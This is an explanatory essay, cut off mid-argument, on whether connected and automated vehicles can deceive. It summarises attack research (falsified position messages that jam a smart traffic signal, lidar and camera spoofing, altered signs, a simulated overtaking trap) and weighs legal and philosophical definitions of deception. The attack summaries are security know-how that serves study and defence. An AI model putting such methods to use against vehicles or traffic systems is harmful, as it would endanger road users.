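# Whether connected and automated vehicles can deceive, or only the people behind them

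## Connected and automated vehicles, and why some are called deceitful

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) does some or all of its own driving and exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or traffic control. In 2022 three researchers proposed the term "deceitful CAV" for a vehicle that hides, manipulates or falsifies information about its travel to gain an advantage or do harm. Other researchers have since adopted the term but doubt that a vehicle can deceive as a person can. The dispute is partly about language, but it also matters for deciding who is responsible for a traffic jam or collision and what engineers and legislators should do to prevent one.

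### What a CAV senses and broadcasts

A car can be automated without being connected, and vice versa. Automated technology performs some or all of the driving task, according to Connected Automated Driving's online taxonomy entry *connected and automated vehicle*. Automatic emergency braking, already present on modern cars, is a modest example. Connected technology shares data with other vehicles, road infrastructure or any other network.

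The driving system (the sensors, software and actuators that drive the vehicle) locates nearby objects with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors have a limited range, and a lorry in the next lane can block their view of a cyclist. Radio messages from other vehicles can provide information about objects the sensors miss.

The standard message in the United States is the Basic Safety Message. *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal Systems Basic Safety Message*, a US government dataset, describes it as a "heartbeat" that a vehicle transmits about ten times a second. Every message contains the vehicle's position (latitude, longitude, elevation) and motion (heading, speed, acceleration). According to a copy of the same description at Open Net Zero, an optional second part can contain the path the vehicle has just taken, a prediction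 of its path, and the state of its lights, wipers and brakes. The compulsory part contains no route, so the path prediction is the closest thing in the message to a statement of where the vehicle is going.

Other vehicles use these messages to give warnings that their own sensors could not support. Iteris' *VS02*, an entry in a reference design for connected-vehicle services, lists features such as forward crash warnings, blind-spot warnings, help with left turns and an electronic brake light, which alerts following cars to hard braking ahead. Traffic lights can receive the messages too. *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications* (2019), a paper from the vehicle-security company ESCRYPT, describes traffic lights that detect approaching vehicles at a distance and change their timing to keep traffic moving. Such equipment is in use on a small scale. A dataset that the US Department of Transportation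 last updated in August 2025 holds seven days of Basic Safety Messages from three junctions in Orem, Utah.

Connected vehicles rely on data from others, so a false message from one car can change what many others do. Khalajiolyaie (2025), in a York University thesis on CAVs, notes that connection introduces system-wide weaknesses in traffic that isolated automated vehicles do not have.

### A traffic signal and one parked car

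Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, worked out how large that effect can be. They studied the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, or I-SIG, which a team of signal experts had developed for the US Department of Transportation. A roadside computer collects the Basic Safety Messages at a junction, keeps the latest track of each vehicle, and uses it to estimate when the vehicle will reach the stop line and how long it will then have to queue. The software looks for the signal plan with the least total delay, measuring each vehicle's delay from when it arrives in the queue to when it can leave. In tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, the system cut total delay by 26.6%.

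The attacker in the study controls one car and can only falsify the position and speed in its messages. Digital certificates do not stop this. Under the department's scheme, which Chen and colleagues assumed worked perfectly, every message carries a signature that shows which enrolled device sent it. But the signature does not show whether the car is really at the position given in the message.

One car among a hundred or more can greatly change the plan, though it should have little effect on an optimal one. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to finish its calculation, so the developers limited how many stages ahead it plans. Within that limit, the software first picks the plans that leave the fewest vehicles unserved and only then compares delays. A false report that one car will arrive late can therefore determine the plan for everyone, which Chen and colleagues call the "last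 vehicle advantage". In simulation, false data from a single car raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. At that maximum, delay is 23.4% higher than at a junction without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234), which more than cancels the system's benefit.

More computing power would remove that weakness, but Chen and colleagues found another. When fewer than 95% of cars have transmitters, I-SIG estimates the positions of the remaining cars from the messages it does receive, and false data distorts the estimate. The researchers tested the attack only in simulation, using traffic they had counted by hand from an hour of video they filmed at a real junction. Queues in the left-turn lanes spilled over and blocked whole approaches, and during the jam 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

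A news article about this research was headlined *Connected cars can lie, posing a new threat to smart cities* (Route Fifty, 2018). But in the attack it describes, a person hacks "her own car", drives to the junction and parks nearby.

### The deceitful CAV

Nikitas, Parkinson and Vallati (2022) named this sort of vehicle in *The Deceitful Connected and Autonomous Vehicle*. Their summary defines it, somewhat circularly, as one that operates deceitfully towards routing and traffic control for "selfish" or malicious purposes. In *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour*, Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin (2024) quote a fuller wording, in which the deceitful CAV is "a vehicle that is deliberately trying to deceive the smart traffic network" from an "ulterior motive". Such vehicles hide, manipulate or deliberately falsify information about their travel intentions,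 path choices and real-time driving decisions to gain an unfair advantage over other vehicles.

The definition is broad. I-SIG needs only positions and speeds, and a false position is enough to disrupt it. "Travel intentions" and "path choices" cover more, including a route that a car reports to a control centre but does not follow. "Real-time driving decisions" extends the term to vehicles that send no false messages. Fossa and colleagues use the term this way for what they call interaction attacks, in which a vehicle manoeuvres to exploit another vehicle's known reactions.

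Nikitas and colleagues sort deceitful conduct into eight behaviours and name eight common forms of cyberattack as examples. They give both lists in the same order, so the items presumably pair off as in the table below. The US Army's field manual on military deception, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), lists sample techniques with names nearly identical to those of the behaviours, and its description of conditioning a target by repetition is very close to the one in Nikitas and colleagues. The two probably share a military source. The last column of the table paraphrases the Army's descriptions.

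| Behaviour | Attack form | Purpose of the matching Army technique |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression or camouflage | Starvation (cutting off a resource that others need) | To make a force look smaller or weaker, or to conceal it |
| Overloading | Denial-of-service (tying up a system so that it cannot respond) | To confuse enemy sensors with many false indicators |
| Mistake | Session hijacking (taking over a connection already in progress) | To make the enemy believe that valuable information has leaked by accident |
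| Substitution | Man-in-the-middle (intercepting and altering messages between two parties) | To swap the false for the real while nothing seems to change |
| Target conditioning | Poisoning (corrupting the data that a system learns from or stores) | To build up an expectation of routine while preparing something else |
| Repackaging capability signatures | Masquerading (posing as another sender) | To create new or misleading profiles |
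| Amplification | Flooding (sending messages in great volume) | To make a force look larger or more capable |
| Reinforcing impression | Spoofing (sending false signals that a system accepts as real) | To portray one course of action while taking another |

A delivery van that stops transmitting before it enters a restricted street would be an example of suppression. Repackaging could be a private car that broadcasts the identity of an ambulance so that the lights turn green for it. In amplification, one transmitter might report forty cars in an empty side street so that the signal gives that street more time. Target conditioning takes longer. A lorry might report the same route every morning for weeks and follow it, until the control centre's forecasts depend on it, and then one morning report the usual route but take another.

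Other entries fit the word "deceitful" less well. A burst of radio traffic that only blocks a channel keeps true information from arriving but doesn't replace it with anything false. The Army's version of overloading does involve falsehood, because an analyst has to sort through fake indicators, but a denial-of-service attack on a roadside computer need not include any false statements about traffic. Nikitas and colleagues still find an element of deception in many kinds of cyberattack, including denial-of-service, so the label covers some conduct that most people would call sabotage.

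The taxonomy also rates each behaviour on five measures: how long it lasts, whether it is local or systemic, how many components of the urban traffic controller it involves, its scale and its impact. These measures are useful because a small attack can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues' parked car affects one junction but can block every lane of an approach. In *One Bus is All it Takes*, Guo, Nikitas and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of deceitful behaviour to a bus service that plans its routes around passengers' requests, and calculated that an attack on a single vehicle could raise operating costs by up to 48%. None of the five measures covers who is behind the behaviour or why, though a traffic engineer may not need to know this to estimate the damage.

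### The words of the mind

Engineers wrote about dishonest vehicles before 2022. *Evaluating Reputation Management Schemes of Internet of Vehicles* (2019) defines deception as a dishonest vehicle submitting false reports about traffic events, such as an accident that never happened. "Deception intensity" is the number of false reports the vehicle sends to a central server per unit of time. Anyone who knows which reports are false can calculate it without considering what the vehicle wanted or what the server believed.

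Nikitas and colleagues' definition differs in this respect. Fossa and colleagues pick out seven of its terms ("deliberately", "ulterior motive", "hide", "manipulate", "falsify", "intentions" and "believe") and observe that all of them primarily describe mental life. "Believe" appears in the description of target conditioning, where the recipient of the data is meant to "believe a normal course of action is being prepared", though in Chen and colleagues' junction the recipient is a roadside computer.

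This difficulty doesn't arise in the Army manual, where the target of a deception is always a decision maker on the other side and the enemy's sensors are normally only a conduit for false information to reach that person. A false position sent to I-SIG also passes through a conduit, but it reaches a scheduling program rather than a person. If the eight behaviours do come from military doctrine, they come from a setting with a commander on each side, and at least one of those commanders is absent on the road.

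Nikitas and colleagues acknowledge the people involved. The summary of their paper describes CAVs "manipulated by users, traffic controllers or third parties" that may then act in deceitful ways. An owner who reprograms her own car to get a green light is cheating other road users, but if an outsider takes over the car without her knowledge, she is one of the victims. The "ulterior motive" in the definition would belong to the owner in the first case and to the outsider in the second, yet the definition attributes it to the vehicle in both. The summary puts "selfish" in quotation marks, as if to warn against taking the word literally, but not "deceitful".

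The same shift between vehicle and driver occurs in *Deception in Autonomous Transport Systems* (2024), edited by Parkinson, Nikitas and Vallati and published by Springer. Its three parts cover smart cities, policy and ethics; uses of artificial intelligence in transport; and cybersecurity. The publisher's summary refers to work on "detecting disobedient vehicles", while a bookseller's chapter list includes a chapter on traffic routing "in the Light of Disobedience of Drivers". Perhaps this misleads nobody. A driver who ignores a routing instruction and a car that departs from its assigned route look the same from a control room, and people say that a clock lies without believing that it intends to deceive.

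In their chapter in that volume, Fossa and colleagues accept classifying interaction attacks as deceitful CAV behaviour, but they argue that words for deception apply to machines only by analogy. In the moral sense, the deceivers are the people who deploy an attacking vehicle, and the deceived are the people who built or use the attacked vehicle and expected it to be safe. Mixing the technical and moral senses, they argue, would confuse two separate problems and lead to ineffective responses.

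The reply leaves three questions open. The first is whether a vehicle can be deceived. At the junction, the lights changed in response to data showing a nonexistent car, but it is not obvious that anything there held a false belief. The second is whether a vehicle can deceive. The parked car sends false coordinates because its owner altered it, so she is the natural person to blame. A driving system that came to mislead other vehicles without anyone planning it would be a harder case. The third is whether the wording matters. Fossa and colleagues warn of ineffective responses but give no example of a defence that failed because someone took "deceitful" too literally, and an engineer might reasonably ask for one before changing the vocabulary.

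## What it means to say a driving system has been deceived

An engineer might say that the owner of the parked car described by Chen and colleagues deceived the roadside computer, but it is hard to say what would count as a belief for a program that schedules traffic lights.

Someone who tampers with a vehicle's sensors tries to make the driving system register an object that is not there or miss one that is. Fossa and colleagues reject the idea that the system then forms false beliefs and acts on them. They consider this account too anthropomorphic and more complicated than the case requires, although the tampering sounds much like tricking a human driver.

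Their own definition includes no mental states in the machine. A machine has been deceived when an outside agent intentionally and successfully makes the data the machine operates on diverge from the actual state of affairs. They add that the divergence must come from an attack by an "antagonistic agent" and not from a malfunctioning sensor or algorithm.

Under this definition, the attempt has to succeed, so a laser beam that misses the sensor deceives nothing. A false message that the software receives and discards doesn't deceive the vehicle either, because the vehicle never operates on it. The computer at the junction was deceived because its records showed a car that would arrive late, no such car was on its way, and the attacker had falsified her messages to produce that result. The only mental state required is the attacker's intention, so nobody has to decide whether the computer believed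 anything.

### Spoofed objects and altered signs

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey many experiments in which researchers sent false signals to a vehicle's sensors or altered what the sensors detect. In the "frustum attack", the attacker adds false lidar points that agree with the camera image, so that comparing the two sensors does not expose the fake. Hallyburton and colleagues, who devised the attack, tested it on three lidar-only designs and on five models that combine lidar with cameras. If the attack works, the vehicle's list of nearby objects includes a car where the road is empty. An outside agent caused this mismatch on purpose, so the definition applies.

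Other attacks leave the sensor's measurements accurate. An attacker can show a picture of a pedestrian on a roadside screen, which may cause a passing vehicle to brake hard. The camera records the screen correctly, but the software misclassifies the picture as a person. The definition covers this case too, because the driving system acts on the classification rather than the raw image.

Altered traffic signs work in the same way. In an experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software read it as 80 km/h. A person looking at the sign would presumably still have seen a 30. Other researchers have made the interference invisible to people. The GhostStripe attack uses flickering light-emitting diodes, which produce stripes in the image because the camera records a picture line by line. Another group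 designed retroreflective patches that affect the reading only when a vehicle's headlights shine on them at night.

The definition covers both these tricks and ones that would also fool a human driver. If someone replaces a 30 sign with a genuine 80 sign from another road, the software reads the new sign correctly, but its data diverge from the facts because the legal limit is still 30. A machine can therefore be deceived even when every part of it works as intended.

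### Dirt and stickers

Suppose a smear of mud on a 30 km/h sign makes the software read 80. The next day someone cleans the sign and attaches a sticker with the same shape and colour as the mud. The camera records the same image, the software again reads 80, and the car speeds up as before. According to the definition, the car was deceived on the second day but not on the first.

An investigator who examined a deceived car would find no difference inside it from a car that had made the same error without being deceived, because "deceived" describes how the error came about. Similarly, a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp could cause an identical burn.

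Researchers have already built attacks similar to this imaginary one. Sato and colleagues designed patterns that look like ordinary dirt on the road. In a demonstration included in Gupta and Passerone's survey, the patterns misled a lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, into steering left. Zhong and colleagues studied shadows that change how software reads road signs. A tree could cast a shadow of the same shape, in which case nobody would have deceived the software.

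Calling a machine "deceived" may still be meaningful, because the word partly describes the cause of an error even when we apply it to people. A driver who misreads a muddy sign and a driver who reads a fake one can end up with the same false belief about the speed limit, but only the second has been deceived. Deceiving a person differs from deceiving a car in its effect, which is a false belief in the person and a data divergence in the car.

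An engineer estimating where and how often an error will recur also needs to know whether mud or a person with stickers caused it. Mud lands on signs more or less at random, but a person can choose the sign outside a school and come back after someone has cleaned it.

The definition requires an intention to cause the divergence, which creates a problem. If someone puts a sticker on a sign to advertise a band, without thinking about automated vehicles, a car may misread the sign. Because the person did not intend the misreading, the car has not been deceived under the definition, although it is in the same condition as a car that has.

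The other problem is the rule that the divergence must not come from a malfunctioning algorithm. A sticker that makes the software read a 30 as an 80 works only because the software is fragile. If that fragility counts as a malfunction, most attacks on image recognition are no longer deception. Fossa and colleagues cannot have meant this, because their own examples include altered traffic signs. They presumably mean that a malfunction alone must not explain the error.

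### "Deception attack" as a technical term

Engineers used the vocabulary of deception for machines long before anyone wrote about deceitful vehicles. Much of it comes from work on control systems. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry define these in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* as computer-based systems that monitor and control physical processes. In a networked control system, sensors send measurements to a controller over a network, and the controller sends commands back. One example is a set of traffic lights that a roadside computer controls by radio.

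*Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) defines a deception attack as one in which the attacker feeds a networked control system false data by replacing or distorting its measurements, its commands or both. The paper contrasts this with denial of service, in which the attacker blocks data. It also describes a replay attack, in which the attacker records true measurements for a while and later plays them back while interfering with the system. For example, a replayed camera feed of an empty street would deceive a driving system while a child was crossing, even though the pictures were genuine. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) also classes replay as a deception attack, along with the injection of invented data.

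This usage is a little wider than Fossa and colleagues' definition because it includes commands. A forged command to release the brakes doesn't describe the world, but a control engineer would still call sending it a deception attack. Fossa and colleagues' definition would cover this case only if the "state of affairs" included what the controller really ordered.

*Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) describes an attacker who jams or overpowers a wireless sensor's signal and substitutes another without learning the true measurement. The paper calls this a kind of spoofing. If the attacker changes only one measurement, or changes measurements at long intervals, the controller may never detect the attack, because the effect on its calculations decays exponentially.

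*Synthesis of Sensor Deception Attacks at the Supervisory Layer of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2020) models an attacker who hijacks some of the sensor readings to "mislead the supervisor" and bring the system into an undesirable state. The supervisor is a control program, and "mislead", though it sounds psychological, means inserting or deleting readings so that the program issues the wrong commands.

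Other models leave out even the attacker's purpose. *Resilient control of networked switched systems subject to deception attack* (2024) treats an attack as a random event that happens at each moment with a fixed, known probability, and justifies this by the randomness and unpredictability of real networks. The same equations would describe a faulty connector that corrupted readings in the same pattern, so they don't distinguish a deliberate attack from an accident. If a deception attack and a denial-of-service attack happen at the same moment in this model, only the denial of service has an effect, presumably because the false reading never arrives.

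Computer security has its own definition of deception, and this one does mention belief. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, defines deception as an event that may result in an authorized entity receiving false data "and believing it to ...". An entity can be a person, an organisation or an automated process, so the definition, read literally, implies that a computer program can believe things.

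Shirey probably means only that the program accepts the data as valid. He is more careful in his entry on "system user", where he notes that the term can refer to people or to processes and advises writers not to use it for a mixture of the two, because readers might interpret a security policy in conflicting ways. His entry on deception also covers both people and processes, but without a warning.

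Shirey's definition also differs from Fossa and colleagues' on intention and success. He treats deception as one of four "threat consequences", and the events that lead to them can be accidental or deliberate, so it seems that mud could deceive a car. But two of the causes he lists for deception, masquerade and falsification, sound deliberate, and he gives neither a subtype for human error or equipment failure, as he does for the accidental exposure of secrets. On success, Shirey requires only an event that "may result" in false belief, while Fossa and colleagues require an actual divergence.

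In his glossary, Shirey classes overloading a system and blocking its communications as "disruption", separate from deception, which supports treating a denial-of-service attack on a traffic computer as sabotage. He also distinguishes data integrity, which means that nobody has changed the values without authority, from the correctness of what the values represent. The parked car's messages have data integrity because they reach the roadside computer unaltered and properly signed, but the position they give is false.

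Shirey's glossary defines "spoof" more narrowly than vehicle research does, as an attempt to gain access by posing as an authorized user. The attacker at the junction has a valid certificate and doesn't pose as anyone else, so in Shirey's terms her conduct is closer to falsification, the use of false data to deceive an authorized entity.

### The mongoose and the snake

In all these cases the attacker supplies false data, alters a sign or shows the camera something fake. Fossa and colleagues are more interested in attackers who do none of this and simply drive. They take the idea from "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines", a 1961 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

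As Fossa and colleagues recount it, Wiener starts with machines that play chess. Making a machine obey the rules is fairly easy, but giving it a good strategy is much harder. If the strategy never changes, an expert will soon work it out, find its weaknesses and win every time. A better machine would learn from earlier games by adjusting the value it gives to pieces and positions according to which moves had worked, so that its play changed as its opponents adapted.

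Wiener then applies this to fights between animals. A mongoose makes a series of feints that provoke a snake to strike and leave the snake badly placed. The snake makes each strike without taking account of the ones before, while the mongoose's movements form a longer pattern that depends on what has already happened in the fight and ends with a bite through the snake's brain. To that extent, Wiener writes, the mongoose "acts like a learning machine". He finds similar contests in bullfighting, fencing and tennis.

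Fossa and colleagues conclude that people could build machines, possibly including cars, that make feints. They admit that many readers will object even to saying that a mongoose deceives a snake, because deception seems to require sophisticated mental capacities. Wiener avoids the objection by describing only behaviour. A movement that resembles the beginning of an attack makes the snake strike, regardless of what, if anything, the snake thinks. This explains why feints work but leaves open whether "deceive" is the right word.

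In Wiener's essay, a chess machine with a fixed strategy loses because its opponent can predict it, and the opponent doesn't have to pretend anything. The snake in the essay is predictable too, but the mongoose fighting it also fakes an attack. An attack on a car might exploit its predictability or its vulnerability to false signals.

### Interaction attacks

In an interaction attack, the attacker must learn how the target's software responds to traffic and then create situations that produce the responses the attacker wants. The attack depends on the target working as its makers intended, without anyone breaking into the software or interfering with the sensors.

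Fossa and colleagues compare this with earlier research on pedestrians, especially an article by Adam Millard-Ball that treats crossing the street as a game of chicken. Today, a pedestrian deciding whether to step into the road has to consider that the driver might be drunk, tired, distracted or aggressive. An automated car that always stops removes most of that risk. Pedestrians could then cross whenever they liked, and the car's passengers would have no way to assert their right of way. Cyclists could take over junctions for the same reason.

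The pedestrian exploits the car, but it would be odd to say that she deceives it, because its sensors correctly register a person in the road. There is a better case for deception if a pedestrian leans off the kerb as if about to cross, the software predicts that she will, and the car brakes, but she stays where she is. The car then acted on a false prediction that she deliberately produced.

Fossa and colleagues use Millard-Ball's case to draw a different distinction. His pedestrians only want to cross, and they put themselves at risk, whereas an interaction attack endangers other people. The attack may also trigger a series of reactions, each harmless by itself, that leads the target into a dangerous position.

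### An overtaking that never ends

To show that such an attack is feasible, Fossa and colleagues simulated two automated vehicles on a straight road with one lane in each direction. Vehicle B comes up behind vehicle A and moves into the opposite lane to overtake. A, the attacker, then tries to stay beside B so that B has no room to return to its lane, either in front of A or behind it. A third vehicle may be coming the other way.

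B accelerates as hard as it can for 4 seconds. If it has not finished overtaking by then, it brakes as hard as it can for 4 seconds and tries to drop in behind A. If that fails, it accelerates again, and it keeps alternating until it gets back into its lane. Fossa and colleagues expect the oncoming vehicle 20 seconds into the simulation, and they count B as having escaped if it gets more than 6 metres ahead of A or behind it by then.

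Neither vehicle can switch instantly between full acceleration and full braking, and Fossa and colleagues made A slower to respond than B. Their settings imply that going from full acceleration to full braking takes A 1.1 seconds and B 1.0 seconds, while going from full braking to full acceleration takes A 2.2 seconds and B about 1.8 seconds. If A only reacts, its timing lags a little further behind B's with every change.

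In the first run, A copies the last acceleration it observed in B and corrects for differences in position and speed. It follows each of B's changes with a delay, and B escapes. In the second run, A has the times of B's switches in advance. During the last second before each switch, it stops copying B and assumes that B's acceleration is zero, so it eases off the accelerator or the brake before B does. This small head start makes up for A's slower response, and B does not get clear in time, although it is more powerful.

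These are two simulated cases with a single set of vehicle limits, and nobody has tried the manoeuvre on a road. Fossa and colleagues suggest that A could predict B's behaviour from data, but in the simulation they gave A the switching times. They also chose a rule for B that makes it easy to trap. B never responds to A keeping pace with it, and neither vehicle can go below 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so B cannot stop. The simulation shows that knowing a fixed rule can be enough to defeat a stronger vehicle. It is little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against the driving system of a real car, which would have more options.

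### Was vehicle B deceived?

Fossa and colleagues present the trapped vehicle, B, as a victim of deception. Under their definition, some of B's data should therefore differ from the facts. But they do not identify any data in B that the attack made false. Nothing they describe gives B a false reading of its own position, A's position or either vehicle's speed. B brakes because it has not managed to overtake within 4 seconds, which is true.

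Perhaps the falsehood concerns A's purpose, which is roughly their answer. They argue that builders of automated vehicles assume other automated vehicles are trying to reach their destinations without a collision. The attacker exploits this assumption. Its moves look like ordinary driving, and the attacked vehicle does not account for the possibility that they are fake, so the malicious plan stays hidden until the target is trapped.

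B's designers did make this presupposition, which explains why they thought a few seconds of acceleration or braking would be enough to get back into the lane. B itself neither calculates nor stores an estimate of whether A is harmless or hostile, and its rule would work the same way if it did.

The definition becomes too broad if a design assumption counts as part of the data on which a machine operates. The definition allows this reading, under which an attacker can cause a divergence by changing the facts while the data stay the same. The result is sometimes sensible, as when someone secretly moves a lane marking after a mapping company has surveyed the road and so makes the stored map false without altering it. But almost any hostile act violates some assumption in a vehicle's design. A driver who speeds up out of spite when another car overtakes him violates the assumption that other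 drivers cooperate, and a man who fells a tree across the road violates the assumption that the road is clear. Calling both of them deceivers would remove the difference between deceiving a vehicle and getting in its way.

A better test is whether the concealment makes any difference. Suppose A radioed its full, true plan to B before the overtaking began. B's rule doesn't use such messages, so B would still accelerate for 4 seconds and brake for 4, and A would still trap it. A feint, by contrast, depends on concealment, because the mongoose's false attack would be useless if the snake responded only to real ones.

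A feint is also hard to find in the simulation. A stays beside B in plain view and does not pretend to turn, slow down or make room. Fossa and colleagues suggest that interaction attacks belong to target conditioning, a category in Nikitas and colleagues' list where an attacker leads the target to expect a routine and then does something else. In the overtaking case, though, A exploits B's routine and never establishes one of its own. B therefore resembles the chess machine with the fixed strategy more than the snake.

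On this evidence, B was exploited and obstructed but not deceived. Two categories in Shirey's glossary come closer to what happened. "Obstruction" means hindering a system's operations, and one sense of "misuse" is causing a component to do something detrimental to security. These categories don't require false data, but they don't fit exactly, because his examples involve blocked communications, overloading and tampering.

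Fossa and colleagues partly anticipate this near the end of their chapter, where they write that the attacked vehicle counts as deceived only "to the extent" that someone has caused its data to diverge from the facts. But B's passengers may well have falsely assumed that the car beside them was driving normally, even if all of B's data was accurate.

Similar manoeuvres could deceive a different driving system. Suppose B predicted the paths of nearby cars and pulled out only when it calculated that the car ahead would hold its speed. An attacker could drive steadily until B had made that prediction, then accelerate as soon as B was in the opposite lane. B would have acted on a false prediction that the attacker had deliberately produced, just like the car that brakes for the pedestrian leaning off the kerb. If so, a vehicle becomes easier to deceive, in Fossa and colleagues' sense, as it gets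 better at anticipating other road users. A vehicle that makes no predictions cannot be deceived in this way, though it may be easy to trap.

### False statements to machines in criminal law

Lawyers faced a similar question when machines began to take payments. Section 15 of the Theft Act 1968 made it an offence in English law to obtain property by deception, but if a thief gave false information only to a machine, it was doubtful that anyone had been deceived. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Fraud Act 2006*, this offence was among those repealed when new legislation came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in January 2007.

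Section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose another person to a risk of loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the defendant must know that it is or might be. Under subsection 5, a representation can count as made when someone submits it to equipment designed to receive, pass on or answer communications, even if no human being is involved.

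According to the official explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006*, the main purpose of this wording is to ensure that a person can commit fraud when a machine responds without any human involvement, as when someone enters a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, had found it unclear whether a person could make a representation to a machine, although it thought a special provision unnecessary. The drafters kept the wording general because they saw no good reason to distinguish software from older cases in which a false statement enters a postal or messenger system and never reaches a person.

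The Act makes it irrelevant whether machines can be deceived, because the offence no longer depends on anyone being deceived. According to the notes, when someone misuses a credit card in a shop, it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived. The intended gain or loss does not have to occur either. The prosecution has to prove what the defendant represented, knew and intended. Fossa and colleagues' definition likewise refers only to the attacker's mental state, but it requires the attack to succeed.

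German legislators closed the gap differently. Ordinary fraud, under section 263 of the German Criminal Code, requires the offender to cause or maintain an error in another person, and a computer was not thought capable of error in that sense. Section 263a, added in 1986, creates a separate offence of computer fraud, which replaces the victim's error with influencing the result of a data-processing operation, for example by using incorrect or incomplete data. The offender must also damage someone's property and intend an unlawful financial advantage. This definition is the closest of these to data divergence, because it describes false input and its effect on a computation without referring to belief.

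Both offences protect property, which limits their use on the road. Someone who sends a false position to a road-charging system to avoid a toll could fall under either. The attacker at the junction also submits a false statement to a device that responds to communications. But section 5 of the English Act restricts gain and loss to money and other property, which excludes an earlier green light.

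The overtaking attack is harder to fit. Under English law, conduct can imply a representation, including one about a person's state of mind. A prosecutor could argue that by making A drive normally, whoever deployed it represented that its purpose was harmless. This would turn Fossa and colleagues' presupposition into a legal claim. The argument would probably fail under subsection 5, because a car that follows a timer while another car keeps pace is not responding to a communication. An offence of endangering other road users would suit the facts better, and the prosecutor would not have to show that anyone or anything had been deceived.

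## Deception as people ordinarily mean it: intention and false belief

In everyday speech, unlike under the Fraud Act, deception still requires a false belief and someone who intends to cause it. A driver who complains that the car ahead deceived her usually means that it led her to expect something that didn't happen, and that she was misled on purpose.

### Deceiving, lying and keeping quiet

Philosophers define deception using the same two parts, intention and false belief. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Thomas Carson defines it roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The traditional definition, as James Edwin Mahon gives it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires that the deceiver know or believe that the belief is false.

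Mahon finds one dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive everyone who saw it. So would a speaker who caused an innocent mix-up. In one of his examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him, because they use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

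Lying differs from deceiving. On the traditional account, a liar makes a statement that she believes to be false to another person, intending him to believe it. If he doesn't believe it, she has still lied, but she hasn't deceived him. Deception requires that someone actually be misled, but it doesn't require a statement. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Suppose a driver flashes her left indicator without intending to turn, and the driver behind expects a turn, as she meant him to. She has deceived him and perhaps also lied, since an indicator has an agreed meaning, much like a semaphore flag. If she misleads him by drifting to the left instead, she has deceived him without lying.

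On Mahon's account, a person can't lie to something she takes to be a non-person, and his examples include robots, goldfish and dogs. But she can lie to people through a machine, for example by giving false answers to a bank's cash machine. The owner of the parked car at Chen and colleagues' junction therefore lied only if she meant some person to believe the false position. She probably didn't, because she wanted the signal plan to change, and that could happen without anyone at the road authority looking at the data.

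It is also doubtful that the attacker deceived anyone. Drivers in the queue may have assumed that the lights were responding to real traffic, but their assumption played no part in her plan. Carson describes a similar case in his 2010 book, which Mahon discusses in *Lying and Deception*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A frightened witness falsely testifies that he did not see the defendant commit a murder. He does it to stay alive and does not intend to give the jury a false belief. Fossa and colleagues would count the system's builders as deceived, but the builders already expected the system to be safe before the attack. The attacker relied on that expectation, and she would have deceived them only if she had also acted to maintain it, such as by making the false track look plausible to anyone who checked.

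Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. Chisholm and Feehan, in a 1977 article that Mahon summarises, count eight ways to deceive. A deceiver can make someone acquire a false belief, keep one, lose a true belief or fail to acquire one, and can do each of these by acting or by letting it happen. On this account, hiding a page of the newspaper from someone would be deception. Mahon replies that ignorance is different from false belief. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is has no false belief about it, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga. On his view, a delivery van that stops transmitting leaves other drivers unaware of it, and it deceives one of them only if she concludes that the street is empty.

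Carson goes further, holding that withholding information can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it, as when a tax adviser keeps quiet about an exemption. If the law required every vehicle to broadcast its position, switching off the transmitter might count for the same reason. Mahon objects in his review that the client's expectation does not show what the adviser intended. This seems right, because a van driver who forgot to switch the transmitter back on would fail to meet the same expectation without intending to deceive anyone.

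The two also disagree about how a deceiver must cause the false belief. In the encyclopedia entry, Mahon reports the view that the deceiver must do it by producing evidence. On this view, someone who operates on Ben's brain to make him believe in vampires does not deceive him, but someone who writes a fake study of vampires for him to read does. Carson allows the belief to be caused in any way, and Mahon concedes in the review that the brain operation at least deserves consideration as deception. Hacking into a driving system to add a nonexistent car directly to its list of objects is like operating on Ben's brain, while showing its camera a picture is like giving him the fake study. Fossa and colleagues' technical definition does not distinguish between these two attacks.

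### The argument from intention

Ordinary deception, then, is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Fossa and colleagues rely on this sense when they trace a vehicle's deception to humans, and their reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. Deception requires an intention to cause a false belief.
2. Driving systems have no such intentions.
3. Therefore driving systems do not deceive.

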